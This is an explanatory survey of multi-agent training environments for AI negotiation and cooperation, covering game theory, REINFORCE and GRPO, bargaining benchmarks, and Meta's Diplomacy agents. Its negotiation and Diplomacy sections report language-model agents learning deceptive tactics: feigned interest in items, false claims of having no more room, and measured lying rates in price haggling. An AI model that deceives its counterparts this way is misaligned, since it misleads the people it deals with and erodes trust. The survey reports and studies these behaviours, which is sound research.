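# Multi-agent training environments for negotiation, persuasion and cooperation in AI: the main examples and what they have shown

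## What is a multi-agent training environment?

A multi-agent environment is a game or simulation in which two or more agents act and each agent's result depends on what the others do. Examples include chess, a simulated market, a negotiation over how to divide some hats and books, and a simple simulated world where players pick fruit from the same orchard. The environment becomes a training environment when researchers use the results of play to change the agents. They have done this with small neural networks since the 1990s, and more recently with language-model agents, which are large language models that act by writing messages and choosing moves.

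Multi-agent environments are of interest largely because they let agents practise skills that a fixed set of examples teaches badly, with other agents that respond to what they do. Whether an offer is good depends on who receives it, and a promise works only if the other side has reason to believe it. There is also a practical concern that developers mostly train agents one at a time, as if their surroundings were fixed, and then release them among many other agents. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of web crawlers that competed to download training data from small code-hosting sites and together knocked some of the sites offline.

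### Agents, policies and rewards

Level-Based Foraging, one of the games in the overview *Multi-Agent Learning Environments*, is simple enough to show all the parts of a multi-agent environment. Agents move around a grid, often eight squares by eight, that contains items. Every agent and every item has a level. An agent can step in one of four directions or try to pick up an item next to it, which works only if the combined levels of the agents trying are at least the item's level. An agent's observation is what it can see, either the whole map or a small window around itself. Its reward is the number it receives for collecting an item. An episode is one playthrough from start to finish, and the return is the sum of the rewards in an episode.

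An agent's policy is the rule that maps what it has observed to what it does next. The rule usually gives each possible action a probability, such as 60% for stepping left and 30% for picking something up. The policy is stored in a neural network, and training changes the probabilities by adjusting the network's weights, which are the numbers inside it.

A language-model agent also has observations, actions and rewards. In Trust-and-Split, a game that Piche and colleagues designed, two players divide ten coins each round. Each player gets a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the player with the losing hand. Each player sends one free-form message, and then both propose at the same time how many coins to keep. If the proposals total more than ten, the players split the coins in proportion to what they asked for. They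 see each other's hands before the next round, so a player can find out that the other one lied. The observation is the text of the game so far, the action is a message or a proposal, and the reward is the value of the coins the player receives.

An agent's co-players are the other agents in the game, whether partners or rivals. Researchers can write co-players by hand, use a trained model with its weights frozen, or use self-play, in which the co-players are current or earlier copies of the agent itself. Self-play automatically supplies an opponent of roughly the right strength at every stage of training. But an agent that only plays its latest copy may do well against recent versions of itself and badly against old ones. Piche and colleagues therefore stored past copies and drew the co-player from them in some games.

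### How a reward changes a policy

Most of the training in this field uses some form of policy gradient. The agent plays, and the training program then makes each action it took more likely if things went better than expected afterwards, and less likely if they went worse. In the classic version, called REINFORCE, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out for language models, the update is

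$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

θ stands for the weights, s for what the agent observed, a for the action it took, and π for the probability that the policy gave to that action. The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make a more likely after observing s. G is the return that followed the action, b is a baseline (roughly, the expected return), and α is a small positive number that sets the step size. The difference G − b is an estimate of the action's "advantage". The update makes the action more likely if this estimate is positive and less likely if it is negative.

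Training tends to go badly without a baseline. If every return in a game is positive, for example, every action the agent tries becomes more likely, including the bad ones, and the good actions become more likely than the bad ones only over a great many episodes. A baseline reduces noise in the updates, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it leaves the average update unchanged as long as it does not depend on the chosen action.

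The baseline traditionally comes from a second network that learns to predict returns, but for a language model this network is about as large as the model itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which saves memory and computation by doing without the second network. The model answers the same question many times (64 in that work), and the group's average reward serves as the baseline.

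This approach needs adapting for games, because a conversation between two agents branches at every turn, and sampling dozens of continuations from each point would take too much compute. Piche and colleagues instead play the whole game several times from the same random seed, so that the deal is identical and only the players' choices differ. They score each playthrough against the average of the others. If four playthroughs of one deal return 30, 26, 14 and 10, the first is compared with the average of the other three, which is 16.7, and gets an advantage of about +13. The last gets about −13. In Trust-and-Split, the agents learned only with this group baseline. The full method reached an average reward of 41 per round, but without the baseline it stalled at 27.

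### Common interest, conflict and mixed motives

How the agents' rewards relate to each other matters more than how the game looks. In a fully cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. Standard examples are Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards and give each other hints, and the kitchen game Overcooked. In a zero-sum game, the rewards add up to zero, so one side's gain is the other's loss. In a mixed-motive game, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. Bargaining is an example, because both sides want a deal but each wants better terms for itself.

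Artificial intelligence became famous for playing zero-sum games such as backgammon, chess, Go and poker. These games are unusually convenient because, with two players, there is a strategy that guarantees a certain result against any opponent. But they are rare among possible games. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) cites a catalogue of the 144 distinct games that two players with two moves each can play, and in the overwhelming majority the players have at least some interest in common. Yet when Dafoe and colleagues counted citations, they found that machine-learning papers were several times as likely as economics papers to cite work on pure conflict. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) still describes mixed-motive test environments as less systematically covered than purely cooperative or purely competitive ones.

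Trust-and-Split is a mixed-motive game. If both players demand all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to one and 5 to the other, for a total of 55. If they let the player who values the coins more take them all, the total is 100. Over many rounds, each player gets the winning hand about equally often, so both would do far better by honestly taking turns. But in any single round, the player with the losing hand gains by demanding all the coins. A game in which each player gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does is called a social dilemma. Defecting means taking the selfish action, and collective welfare is the sum of all players' payoffs.

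### The prisoner's dilemma

The simplest social dilemma has two players who each choose, without seeing the other's choice, to cooperate or to defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied the puzzle at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the prison story came afterwards. A common choice of payoffs is this one, with player A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
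| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A therefore does better by defecting whatever B does, and the same holds for B. So both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

Repetition changes this, because a player can now respond to a defection by defecting in the next round. The best-known strategy that does so is tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. If there is a 90% chance of another round after each one, a game lasts ten rounds on average, and a player who always cooperates with tit for tat can expect 30 points. One who always defects gets 5 in the first round and 1 in each round after that, about 14 in all. One who alternates between defecting and cooperating gets about 26. Even a purely self-interested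 player therefore does best by cooperating. With these payoffs, that remains true as long as the chance of another round is at least two in three, below which alternating does better.

The argument works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends after round ten, they have no reason to cooperate in that round. They then have no future cooperation to protect in round nine, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma*, however, people in long games of fixed length play much as they do in open-ended ones, except in the last few rounds. Learning agents may behave similarly, since Piche and colleagues found no difference in outcome between training on games of fixed and random length.

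Tit for tat became famous through Robert Axelrod, who invited game theorists in the early 1980s to enter programs in a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. It won, and then won a second tournament whose entrants had all seen the results of the first. Axelrod credited its success to being nice (it never defects first), quick to retaliate, quick to forgive and easy to read. It is not the only solution to the game, because two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists have proved that equilibria exist for every level of cooperation in between. Repeating the game makes reciprocity worthwhile only if the other player also reciprocates.

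### When the co-players learn too

An agent learning to bargain can't rely on what it learned yesterday in the way an agent learning to walk through a maze can, because its co-player is also learning. It may discover that low offers get accepted, but by the time it has settled on making them, the co-player has learned to refuse them. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, name this as one of two basic obstacles in the field. The co-player also learns from the agent's own moves, so cheating a partner earns points today but makes that partner more suspicious tomorrow.

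The policy-gradient update above does not account for any of this. In naive multi-agent training, each agent applies the update to its own reward and treats the others as part of a fixed world. In social dilemmas, this tends to end in mutual defection. Training all the agents jointly, with shared information, avoids the problem of each agent's environment changing as the others learn, but it takes a lot of computation and is impossible when rival companies build the agents.

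The other obstacle is that a game can have many equilibria. Mutual tit for tat and mutual defection are both equilibria of the endlessly repeated prisoner's dilemma. A training run that converges has reached a stable point, but it may be a terrible one, and which one it reaches can depend on chance. Piche and colleagues used a method designed to produce cooperation, and 2 of their 8 training runs still ended in greedy play. A result from a single run in a mixed-motive game is therefore weak evidence, even if the learning curve looks clean.

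### Training by reward, training by imitation, and testing

Researchers use these environments in three ways that are easy to mix up, because the published transcripts can look identical.

In training by reward, the agent's parameters change according to how its own games turned out. In training by imitation, they change so that the agent reproduces recorded play, usually by a stronger model. *DeepSeekMath* expresses both with the same gradient formula, but they differ in where the examples come from and how much each one counts. Imitation uses a fixed collection in which every example has a weight of 1. Reward training uses the model's own attempts, weighted by how well they went, and a bad attempt can have a negative weight. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes both methods. One model learned to reason through rewards for correct answers, without human demonstrations, and smaller models then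 learned by imitating the stronger one. In a hybrid method, a model plays many games and then imitates only the ones that ended well.

This distinction affects how to interpret a result. If an agent trained by imitation bargains politely, it may have learned to do so entirely from its teacher and not from the game.

The remaining use involves no training. A researcher describes the game to a finished language model in a prompt, lets it play, and records what it does, leaving its weights unchanged. This is easy to do, so it is common, and it can reveal what habits a model already has. It doesn't show how training in the game would change those habits. In Piche and colleagues' experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, all the language models they tried began with average rewards above the level of greedy play, but drifted down to greedy play under naive training by reward. Testing the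 models only before training would have suggested that they were fairly cooperative.

Famous games pose a further problem for prompted tests, because language models have almost certainly seen descriptions of these games in training. For this reason, Piche and colleagues removed the name "prisoner's dilemma" from their prompts and relabelled the moves A and B.

### Four findings of increasing strength

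When agents in one of these environments start to cooperate, researchers can interpret the behavior in several ways, some of which need much more evidence than others.

The weakest finding is that an agent is skilled at the game, and a rising return against the kind of co-players it trained with is enough to show this. Success with new partners is harder, and the evidence for it is good results in zero-shot coordination, where the agent plays with partners it never met in training. Skill at the game does not guarantee success with new partners. When Piche and colleagues trained agents on the sum of both players' rewards, pairs of those agents earned about 50 each per round in Trust-and-Split, almost the maximum. Against greedy agents they earned 17.5, while the greedy agents earned 50.6.

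A cooperative norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect each other to follow. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish norms, which are backed by informal sanctions, from conventions such as which side of the road to drive on, which last because nobody gains by breaking them. To show that a group has a norm, researchers would need to see members follow the rule, react when others break it, and continue doing both after whoever introduced the rule has left.

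Shared identity, in which an agent treats the group's outcome as its own, is the most demanding of the four. Evidence for it would be an agent that acts for the group when doing so does not increase its own reward. Much impressive-looking cooperation fails this test. A tit-for-tat player facing another in a long game cooperates in every round, but this also earns it 30 points instead of 14, so a selfish agent would do the same. Agents rewarded with the group's total cannot provide the evidence either, at least while that reward is in place, because helping the group increases their own reward.

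## What do agents learn when they are rewarded for the deals they strike?

Negotiation suits training by reward because a deal is easy to score but requires the other side's consent. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) were the first to train neural networks end to end to negotiate in ordinary English, and most later work follows their pattern.

### Dividing books, hats and balls

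Two players see the same five to seven items, a mix of books, hats and balls, and have to agree on who gets what. Each player has private values for the items, and the whole pile is worth 10 to each of them. They chat in free text. When one of them signals that they have a deal, both separately enter the division they think they agreed on, and both score zero if the entries differ. They may also give up after ten turns, in which case both score zero.

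Suppose the pile holds 1 book, 2 hats and 3 balls, with these values per item:

| | Book | Hat | Ball | Whole pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| **B** | 4 | 0 | 2 | 10 |

If A takes the hats and B takes everything else, A scores 6 and B scores 10, for a total of 16, the highest possible. If A takes one of each instead, both players get three items, which looks fair, but A scores 5 and B scores 4, for a total of 9. Neither can see that both are worse off without learning something about the other's values.

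Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 such dialogues between paid online workers and trained a network to imitate them. The network wrote fluently but gave in too easily. They then had it negotiate with a frozen copy of itself and used REINFORCE to make messages that led to high scores more likely. They also had the agent plan by simulating dialogue, which it could do because it had learned to predict both sides' words. Before each turn, it drafted ten candidate messages, simulated five continuations of the conversation for each, and sent the message with the best average score.

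The table gives average scores out of 10, with failed negotiations counted as zero and the agent's score first.

| Agent | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| With reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| With planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| With both | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

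The gains are large against the imitation agent but mostly disappear against people. The agent with both methods outscored its human partners, but so many negotiations failed that its average of 4.6 was no better than that of the imitation agent it started from, which conceded easily. It tended to rephrase the same demand every turn. This worked on the frozen imitation agent, but people often preferred zero points to giving in.

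When the tougher agents did reach a deal with people, it was more often efficient. About 82% of their deals left no way to make one side better off without hurting the other, compared with 66% of the imitation agent's deals. An agent that refuses to give up its hats forces the other side to look for a different trade.

The best-known finding is that the agents feigned interest in things they did not want. In one dialogue, the agent valued only the two hats. It first asked for everything except the ball, then gave up the books as if this were a concession, and got the hats and a full 10 points. B could do the same in the example above, by demanding the hats and then trading them for the book and all the balls. Lewis and colleagues call this deception, and say the agents learned it without anyone designing it. They report numerous cases but not how often it happened. An agent that simply demanded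 a lot and then backed down would produce much the same transcript, so there is only weak evidence that the agent was modelling its partner's beliefs, although the partner is misled either way.

The agents also drifted away from human English when Lewis and colleagues updated both at once, because the reward did not depend on whether a person could understand the messages. To contain the drift, they froze the partner, so that it kept responding to English as it had learned it from people. They also made one update by imitation on the human dialogues after every four updates by reward.

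### Why selfish agents ignored each other's messages

*Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) left out human language to see whether agents would invent their own. The agents divided peppers, cherries and strawberries, again with private values, and had up to two ways to communicate. One was a proposed division, which bound the sender if the other side accepted it. The other was a string of arbitrary symbols, which was not binding and which the receiver could not verify. Economists call such messages cheap talk.

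Cao and colleagues drew the length of each negotiation at random, between four and ten turns. With a fixed limit of ten, the agent that moved first could wait until its last turn and then make a lopsided offer, leaving the other agent to accept it or get nothing.

When each agent's reward was its own score, exchanging symbols did not help. Pairs that could send only symbols reached 75% of the best possible total, against 77% for pairs that could not communicate at all. Pairs that could also see each other's proposals reached 87%. The selfish agents mostly repeated a single symbol whatever the items were. When the reward was the sum of both scores, pairs with only symbols reached 99%. Pairs with this reward already reached 95% without communicating, so the gain was small, but the messages did have content. Cao and colleagues trained a separate network to guess the agents' private values from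 the messages. It got 81% of the second agent's values right, where chance was 20%, but only 26% of the first agent's, so the second agent had become the speaker and the first the listener.

The reason is the agents' incentives. Suppose that some symbol came to mean "I value hats highly", and that partners gave up more hats when they saw it. A selfish agent would then gain by sending the symbol whether or not it valued hats, if only to have something to trade away later. Once it sends the symbol in every game, the partner learns nothing from it and does best to ignore it. The sender then has no reason to choose one symbol over another. Two agents with the same goal avoid this problem, because misleading the partner would lower the sender's own reward. The economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out the general theory in 1982. In their model, messages become vaguer as the two sides'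 interests move apart, and beyond a certain gap they carry no information.

Lewis and colleagues' agents were just as selfish, yet they plainly influenced their partners with words, probably because those partners were frozen. Each partner had learned from mostly honest people what "I need the hats" means, and it could not learn to discount the claim.

Cao and colleagues' agents also had no memory of earlier games, so they never faced consequences for lying. The researchers suspected that repeated play would make messages more trustworthy. Trust-and-Split is based on this idea and tells each player after the round whether the other lied. The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) reports a similar failure of cheap talk in a 2019 experiment with selfish agents in social dilemmas.

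### Haggling between language models

Language models can already hold a conversation before they are trained to negotiate, and their training data includes a good deal about bargaining. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) introduces an environment that tests and trains them on the simplest kind of deal, the price of one item. The buyer has a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum. If the buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, there is a surplus of $40 to divide, and a price of $70 gives the buyer three quarters of it. In about a third of the generated cases, the seller's minimum is above the buyer's maximum, so the right result is no deal. Neither side knows whether a deal is possible.

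In free conversation, it is often unclear whether "I was thinking around $70" is an offer. Bergemann and colleagues therefore gave agents one command for sending messages and another for making binding offers. Other commands let them accept or reject an offer, look up past market prices, or quit. The seller posts the first price, and the two sides alternate for up to ten rounds. A program can compute the result without interpreting any text. The items are 2,332 real listings from Craigslist and Amazon.

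In the test, five leading models of 2025 each played buyer and seller against every model, including themselves. Each of the 25 pairings negotiated over the same 600 items, making 15,000 negotiations in all. OpenAI's o3 did best in both roles. It kept 47% of the surplus in completed deals as a buyer and 77% as a seller. It also closed the most deals, reaching agreement in 98% of the negotiations where a deal was possible as a buyer and 96% as a seller. Gemini 2.5 Pro came second in both roles. All the models did better as sellers, partly because the seller names the first price.

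The tactics that went with winning were an extreme opening followed by steady concessions. As a seller, o3 first asked for about three times its minimum, while the other four asked for about twice theirs, and it then came down faster than any of them. As a buyer, it conceded the least. Bergemann and colleagues interpret the seller's long descent as a way to find out what each buyer is willing to pay. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accommodating buyer, giving up two thirds of its remaining room in each round. It got the smallest share, 24%, and still made the fewest deals, 86%.

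These are correlations across five models that differ in many other ways, and nobody varied the tactics while holding the model fixed. Every model's prompt also included advice to open aggressively and concede slowly, so the tournament partly measures how well each model followed that advice.

When no price suited both sides, GPT-4.1 still sold to o3 below its own minimum in 11.5% of negotiations, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 9.5%. When o3 negotiated with itself, the seller never made this mistake.

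### Closing the deal at any price

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two smaller open-weight models, Qwen3 with 8 and 14 billion parameters. The models first imitated negotiations that DeepSeek-R1 had played against itself. They then negotiated with a fixed GPT-4.1, and group relative policy optimisation adjusted them according to this reward:

$$R = 0.5\,R_{\text{parsing}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{execution}} + 0.5\,R_{\text{constraints}} + R_{\text{utility}}$$

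Each part of the reward lies between 0 and 1. The first two reward well-formed commands that run without errors. The third rewards consistency, such as not accepting a worse price than one the agent has already turned down. The last is the agent's share of the surplus if there is a deal, and 0 otherwise.

Imitation made the models tougher negotiators. The smaller model's share against GPT-4.1 rose from 22% to 41% as a buyer and from 33% to 61% as a seller. But the larger model, as a seller, closed only 49% of possible deals, down from 97%. Reinforcement learning then undid nearly all of this. The larger model's deal rate rose back to 99%, and its share fell to 40%, almost the same as before training. The smaller model's share as a buyer fell to 20%.

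Reinforcement learning also reversed the smaller model's progress in avoiding losses. As a seller in cases where no price suited both sides, the model made a deal 4% of the time before training, 0.5% after imitation and 4% again after reinforcement learning. Against o3-mini, which it had not faced in training, it made a deal in 6.5% of such cases after reinforcement learning.

Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward formula, which gives a utility reward of 0 both to an agent that walks away and to one that sells at a loss. An agent therefore loses nothing by agreeing when no profitable deal is possible, and gains something by agreeing when one is. If it can't tell which situation it is in, it should agree. They suggest an explicit penalty for loss-making deals but did not test one.

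Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a very different result using a reward with such a penalty in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer, with an untrained copy as the seller, and software stopped the seller from going below its cost. The buyer's reward was its share of the surplus, 0 for no deal, and −1 if it ever offered more than its budget.

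Training went through four phases. In the first dozen iterations, the buyer learned that low opening offers earned it more reward. Between iterations 12 and 20 its offers were so low that sellers refused them, and the number of deals dropped. It then raised its offers somewhat and the number of deals recovered. From iteration 30 it lowered its opening offers again, but it kept talking for longer and still closed about 90% of deals. Its average reward ended at 0.77, compared with 0.01 before training and 0.40 for the much larger GPT-5.4. Against GPT-5.4 as the seller, the trained buyer still earned 0.41, more than twice as much as GPT-5.4 earned as the buyer, although it closed fewer deals (75% against 91%).

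Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to persuasion. In one of their examples, with a budget of $56, the untrained model opened at $50 and offered the full $56 on its next turn. The trained model opened at $10, rose to $30, and got a deal after saying, "I can go no higher," although it had $26 left. It is hard to tell from transcripts and longer conversations whether such statements swayed the seller or the low offers were enough. Testing a version of the agent that could make offers but not speak would have settled the question.

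The comparison with Bergemann and colleagues suggests that the reward matters but does not isolate its effect, because the model, the opponent and the training recipe also differed. It does show that agents trained with reinforcement learning do not always learn to give in.

### Frontier models against business students

Scores against other models don't show how good any of these agents are by human standards. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PieArena* with exercises from a business school's negotiation course. They trained no models, so their results describe how existing models already behave.

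At the end of the course, students negotiated with GPT-5 through a chat window. In the first exercise, a student sold a property to the model and only the price was open. GPT-5 took an average of 60.3% of the surplus over 68 sessions. The second exercise was a job offer with several terms, such as salary and start date. The students took 53.8% over 40 sessions, a lead small enough to be due to chance. They had also just been coached on this kind of negotiation, while GPT-5 had extra prompts that made it track the other side's preferences and plan each round. Overall, GPT-5 did better than the students at haggling over a price and about as well when the two sides could trade one term for another. GPT-5 came out in 2025, and current models may well do better.

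In a similar job exercise, Zhu and colleagues also measured how much value two negotiators of the same kind create together. Pairs of students reached 87% of the maximum and two copies of GPT-5 reached 96%, but two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80%, significantly less than the students. With the extra prompts, no model did significantly worse than the students, which suggests that the weaker models had mostly failed to work out what the other side wanted.

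The models lied at very different rates, according to other language models acting as judges, such as about 11% for Grok 4 and about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro. They often lied more when negotiating only the price. For o4-mini, the rate was 47% in price negotiations and 6% in those with several terms. When price is the only term, a negotiator has few arguments besides claims about rival quotes, which are hard to check. Models that lied more than their opponent tended to get a slightly larger share, by about two percentage points for a typical difference in lying.

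### Own share, joint value, or any deal at all

The best way to divide the items from the beginning of this section depends on the reward. If the reward counts only whether the players agree, giving A one of each item is as good as any other division, although it wastes 7 of the 16 available points. If the reward is the sum of both scores, A should take the hats and leave the rest, even though it gets only 6 points to B's 10. If A's reward is its own score, it should press for the balls as well and leave B with the book. A then gets 9 points and B gets 4, so A gains 3 points but the total falls to 13.

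In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026) rewarded agents for the plan they agreed on, not for either side's share. They gave two copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model opposing outlooks, such as cutting costs and maximising quality, and had them discuss a dilemma for up to seven turns. In one case, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison, and one agent stands for confidentiality and the other for justice. A separate language model decided whether the agents had agreed on a concrete plan. If they had, it scored a final summary of the plan from 0 to 5 by how far it advanced knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality, a set of goals that Anantaprayoon and colleagues call Collective Agency. If they had not, the reward was 0. Anantaprayoon and colleagues updated the model only on what it wrote in the discussion, not on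 the summary, so that it would learn to negotiate better rather than just describe the outcome better.

Over training, the share of discussions that ended in agreement rose from about 91% to 97%, and the number of rounds needed to agree fell from 2.3 to 1.9. A different judge preferred the trained model's way of resolving conflicts to the original model's in 63% of the comparisons where its verdict was consistent. The judge also preferred the trained model's way in 73% of comparisons with a model that had trained alone on the same goals. That solo model had become worse than the original at resolving conflicts, tending to give answers that fit the goals but were impractical, so practising with an opponent seems to have helped. However, Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not separate the effect of the negotiation from the effect of the dilemmas themselves.

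They also point out that faster agreement may just mean premature compromise. No one measured how well the plans served each of the two outlooks. In terms of the books and hats, the agents may have learned to find the 16-point division or to settle quickly for the 9-point one, and the published results don't show which. Scoring disagreement as zero encourages agents to settle, as did the reward that made Bergemann and colleagues' sellers too eager to close.

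An agent rewarded for its own share of a deal may still create value for both sides, but only as a by-product. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, trained Gemma 4 models of four sizes to sell under contracts with seven to ten terms. The two sides had conflicting interests on some terms, such as price, while other terms left room for trades. The reward was the seller's own utility, from 0 for its worst possible contract to 1 for its best, with a penalty for failing to agree. Each trained model then faced two new buyers, in 1,152 negotiations.

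The two larger models gained 0.063 and 0.078 points over their untrained versions, and the buyer lost about nine tenths as much. The combined value of the deals barely changed. Tabacof and Joglekar then repeated the training with the same reward but larger steps (three times the learning rate). The buyer's loss was then about half of the seller's gain, and combined value rose. Changing the learning rate therefore altered how much the buyer lost even though the reward stayed the same, but part of the difference may be luck because they trained each version only once.

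In both cases the larger sellers learned to open by proposing their own terms. The 12-billion-parameter model did this in 2% of negotiations before training and in 77% after training with the larger steps. A very small model, trained with steps ten times the original size, improved mainly against the buyer from the same model family as its training partners. Lewis and colleagues saw the same weakness when their agents went from negotiating with a frozen network to negotiating with people.

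Agents rewarded for the joint value of a deal don't compete over their shares, but selfish agents can exploit them. Cao and colleagues tested this by placing one selfish agent in a community of ten others, some selfish and some rewarded for joint value. When it negotiated with the joint-reward agents, it got between 76% and 100% of the most it could have got. It did best when it could identify the other agents, because it could then learn which ones would give way.

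## What has the game of Diplomacy shown about alliances and promises?

In the negotiations described so far, two agents made a deal and the software carried it out. The board game Diplomacy has seven players, and they can break their agreements. Each player controls a European power on the eve of the First World War and tries to capture more than half of the map's supply centres. Every turn, players first talk privately in pairs, and then all seven reveal their orders at the same time.

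Players need each other because all units are equally strong. In an example from *AI for the board game Diplomacy* (Bachrach and Kramár, 2022), a red unit in Burgundy and a blue unit in Gascony both try to enter Paris, and neither gets in. If a second red unit, in Picardy, supports the first, red takes Paris. Units can also support another player's units, and much of the talking is about who will support whom. But a player who promises support may attack instead. Since only one player can win outright, even good allies have a reason to turn on each other eventually.

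### Why self-play was not enough

Self-play had produced superhuman programs for chess, Go and poker. In two-player zero-sum games, the right kind of self-play finds a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. This guarantee doesn't hold in games like Diplomacy, where an agent needs allies. An agent that has trained only with copies of itself can settle on habits that work among the copies but make no sense to people.

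Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, report that a self-play algorithm that was superhuman in two-player Diplomacy did poorly in games with several people, even in a version of the game without conversation. They suggest that self-play worked in multiplayer poker because poker offers few opportunities to cooperate.

People who play Diplomacy without talking still follow conventions. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Meta's Diplomacy agents, describes some of these conventions in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Players often take a move into a neighbour's home territory as an act of war. Supporting a neighbour's unit that needs no help is an offer of friendship. Agents that train only with copies of themselves have no particular reason to learn either convention.

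Meta's agent for this silent version, Diplodocus, also learned through self-play, but with a penalty for playing differently from humans. In one game it moved into Zijlstra's home territory, then repeatedly gave his units support they did not need. After he began to cooperate and left himself a little exposed, Diplodocus launched a crippling attack. This is one player's memory of one game, and the agent may have made the friendly-looking moves for other reasons.

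### How CICERO worked

For the full game, Bakhtin and colleagues built CICERO, which combined a planning program with a language model of 2.7 billion parameters. The language model learned from about 40,000 online games in which people exchanged almost 13 million messages.

On each turn, CICERO first predicted what the other players would do. A model trained to imitate people made an initial guess from the board and the conversation. Imitation alone was unreliable, because such a model can pick up accidental correlations between words and moves. CICERO therefore assumed that each player wants to do well but does not stray far from what people usually do. In the formula, player i chooses a policy π to maximise

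$$U_i = u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here u is the player's expected payoff given the other players' policies, π₋ᵢ. The imitation model's prediction is τ, the last term measures how far the player's policy departs from it, and λ sets the size of the penalty for departing. Suppose people in some position attack 10% of the time and hold 90% of the time, and attacking is worth 0.2 more than holding. The formula then predicts an attack 12% of the time with λ at 1, 45% of the time with λ at 0.1, and almost always with λ at 0.02.

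CICERO then chose its own best reply to these predictions, with a much smaller penalty for unusual moves. It learned to estimate which positions were good through self-play, which also penalized unusual moves. The self-play games contained no conversation because simulating it would have taken too much computation.

The language model then received the move CICERO planned to make and a move it wanted from the other player, and wrote a message to match. If CICERO planned to enter Bulgaria with the other player's help, for example, the model might write, "Could you support me into BUL in return?" To teach it this, Bakhtin and colleagues had labelled every message in the human games with the moves it seemed to be about. The model that produced the labels learned only from situations where the players appeared to be telling the truth, because when players lie, their messages don't match their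 moves.

Finally, filters discarded messages that were nonsensical, contradicted CICERO's plan or revealed too much to an enemy. CICERO recalculated this plan whenever it sent or received a message.

Reinforcement learning therefore shaped CICERO's moves, while its way of talking came from imitating people. Nobody rewarded it for persuading anyone.

Between August and October 2022, CICERO played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who had not been told that one of the players was a program. Its average score was 25.8% and its opponents' was 12.4%, while an equal split among seven players would give each 14.3%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Its opponents were strangers, so its skill was not limited to playing with its training partners.

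### Did CICERO win by persuading people?

A high score doesn't show how much the conversations contributed to it. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) ran 24 more games, with two to four people in each and copies of CICERO in the remaining seats. CICERO won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if it had been no better than the people. For all seven countries, it also finished with more supply centres on average than people playing the same country.

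To measure persuasion, Wongkamjan and colleagues asked people to enter their planned moves before they began talking. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient made the suggested move without having already planned it. People succeeded in 21.1% of their attempts to persuade other people, and CICERO in 10.9% of its attempts. Both attempted persuasion in about 8% of their messages.

Unlike the people in the league, these players knew there were bots in the game, and by the end they were fairly good at identifying them. Some may have ignored good suggestions because they came from a machine, so the gap may partly reflect distrust.

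Wongkamjan and colleagues also had CICERO play 180 games against itself, with three copies able to send messages and four silent. The copies that could send messages averaged at most 0.2 more supply centres than the silent ones, a difference that could easily be chance. By comparison, copies playing France averaged 2.8 more than those playing Russia. So CICERO hardly needed to talk when playing against copies of itself, but it might still need to among people, who may distrust a neighbour that never answers.

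CICERO could coordinate with strangers well enough to use its strong tactics, but it was worse than people at changing anyone's mind. This evidence falls short of showing that it learned to cooperate. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves, and did not model how they might affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

### Was CICERO honest?

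Bakhtin and colleagues describe CICERO as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They base this mainly on its design, which tied each message to the move CICERO was planning at that moment. Expert players judged 93% of its messages consistent with its plan, even before filtering, compared with 83% for a version that did not receive the plan.

Wongkamjan and colleagues' games offer some support. Their software flagged a broken commitment in 0.8% of CICERO's messages to people and in 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the flagged cases were real, so these rates are rough.

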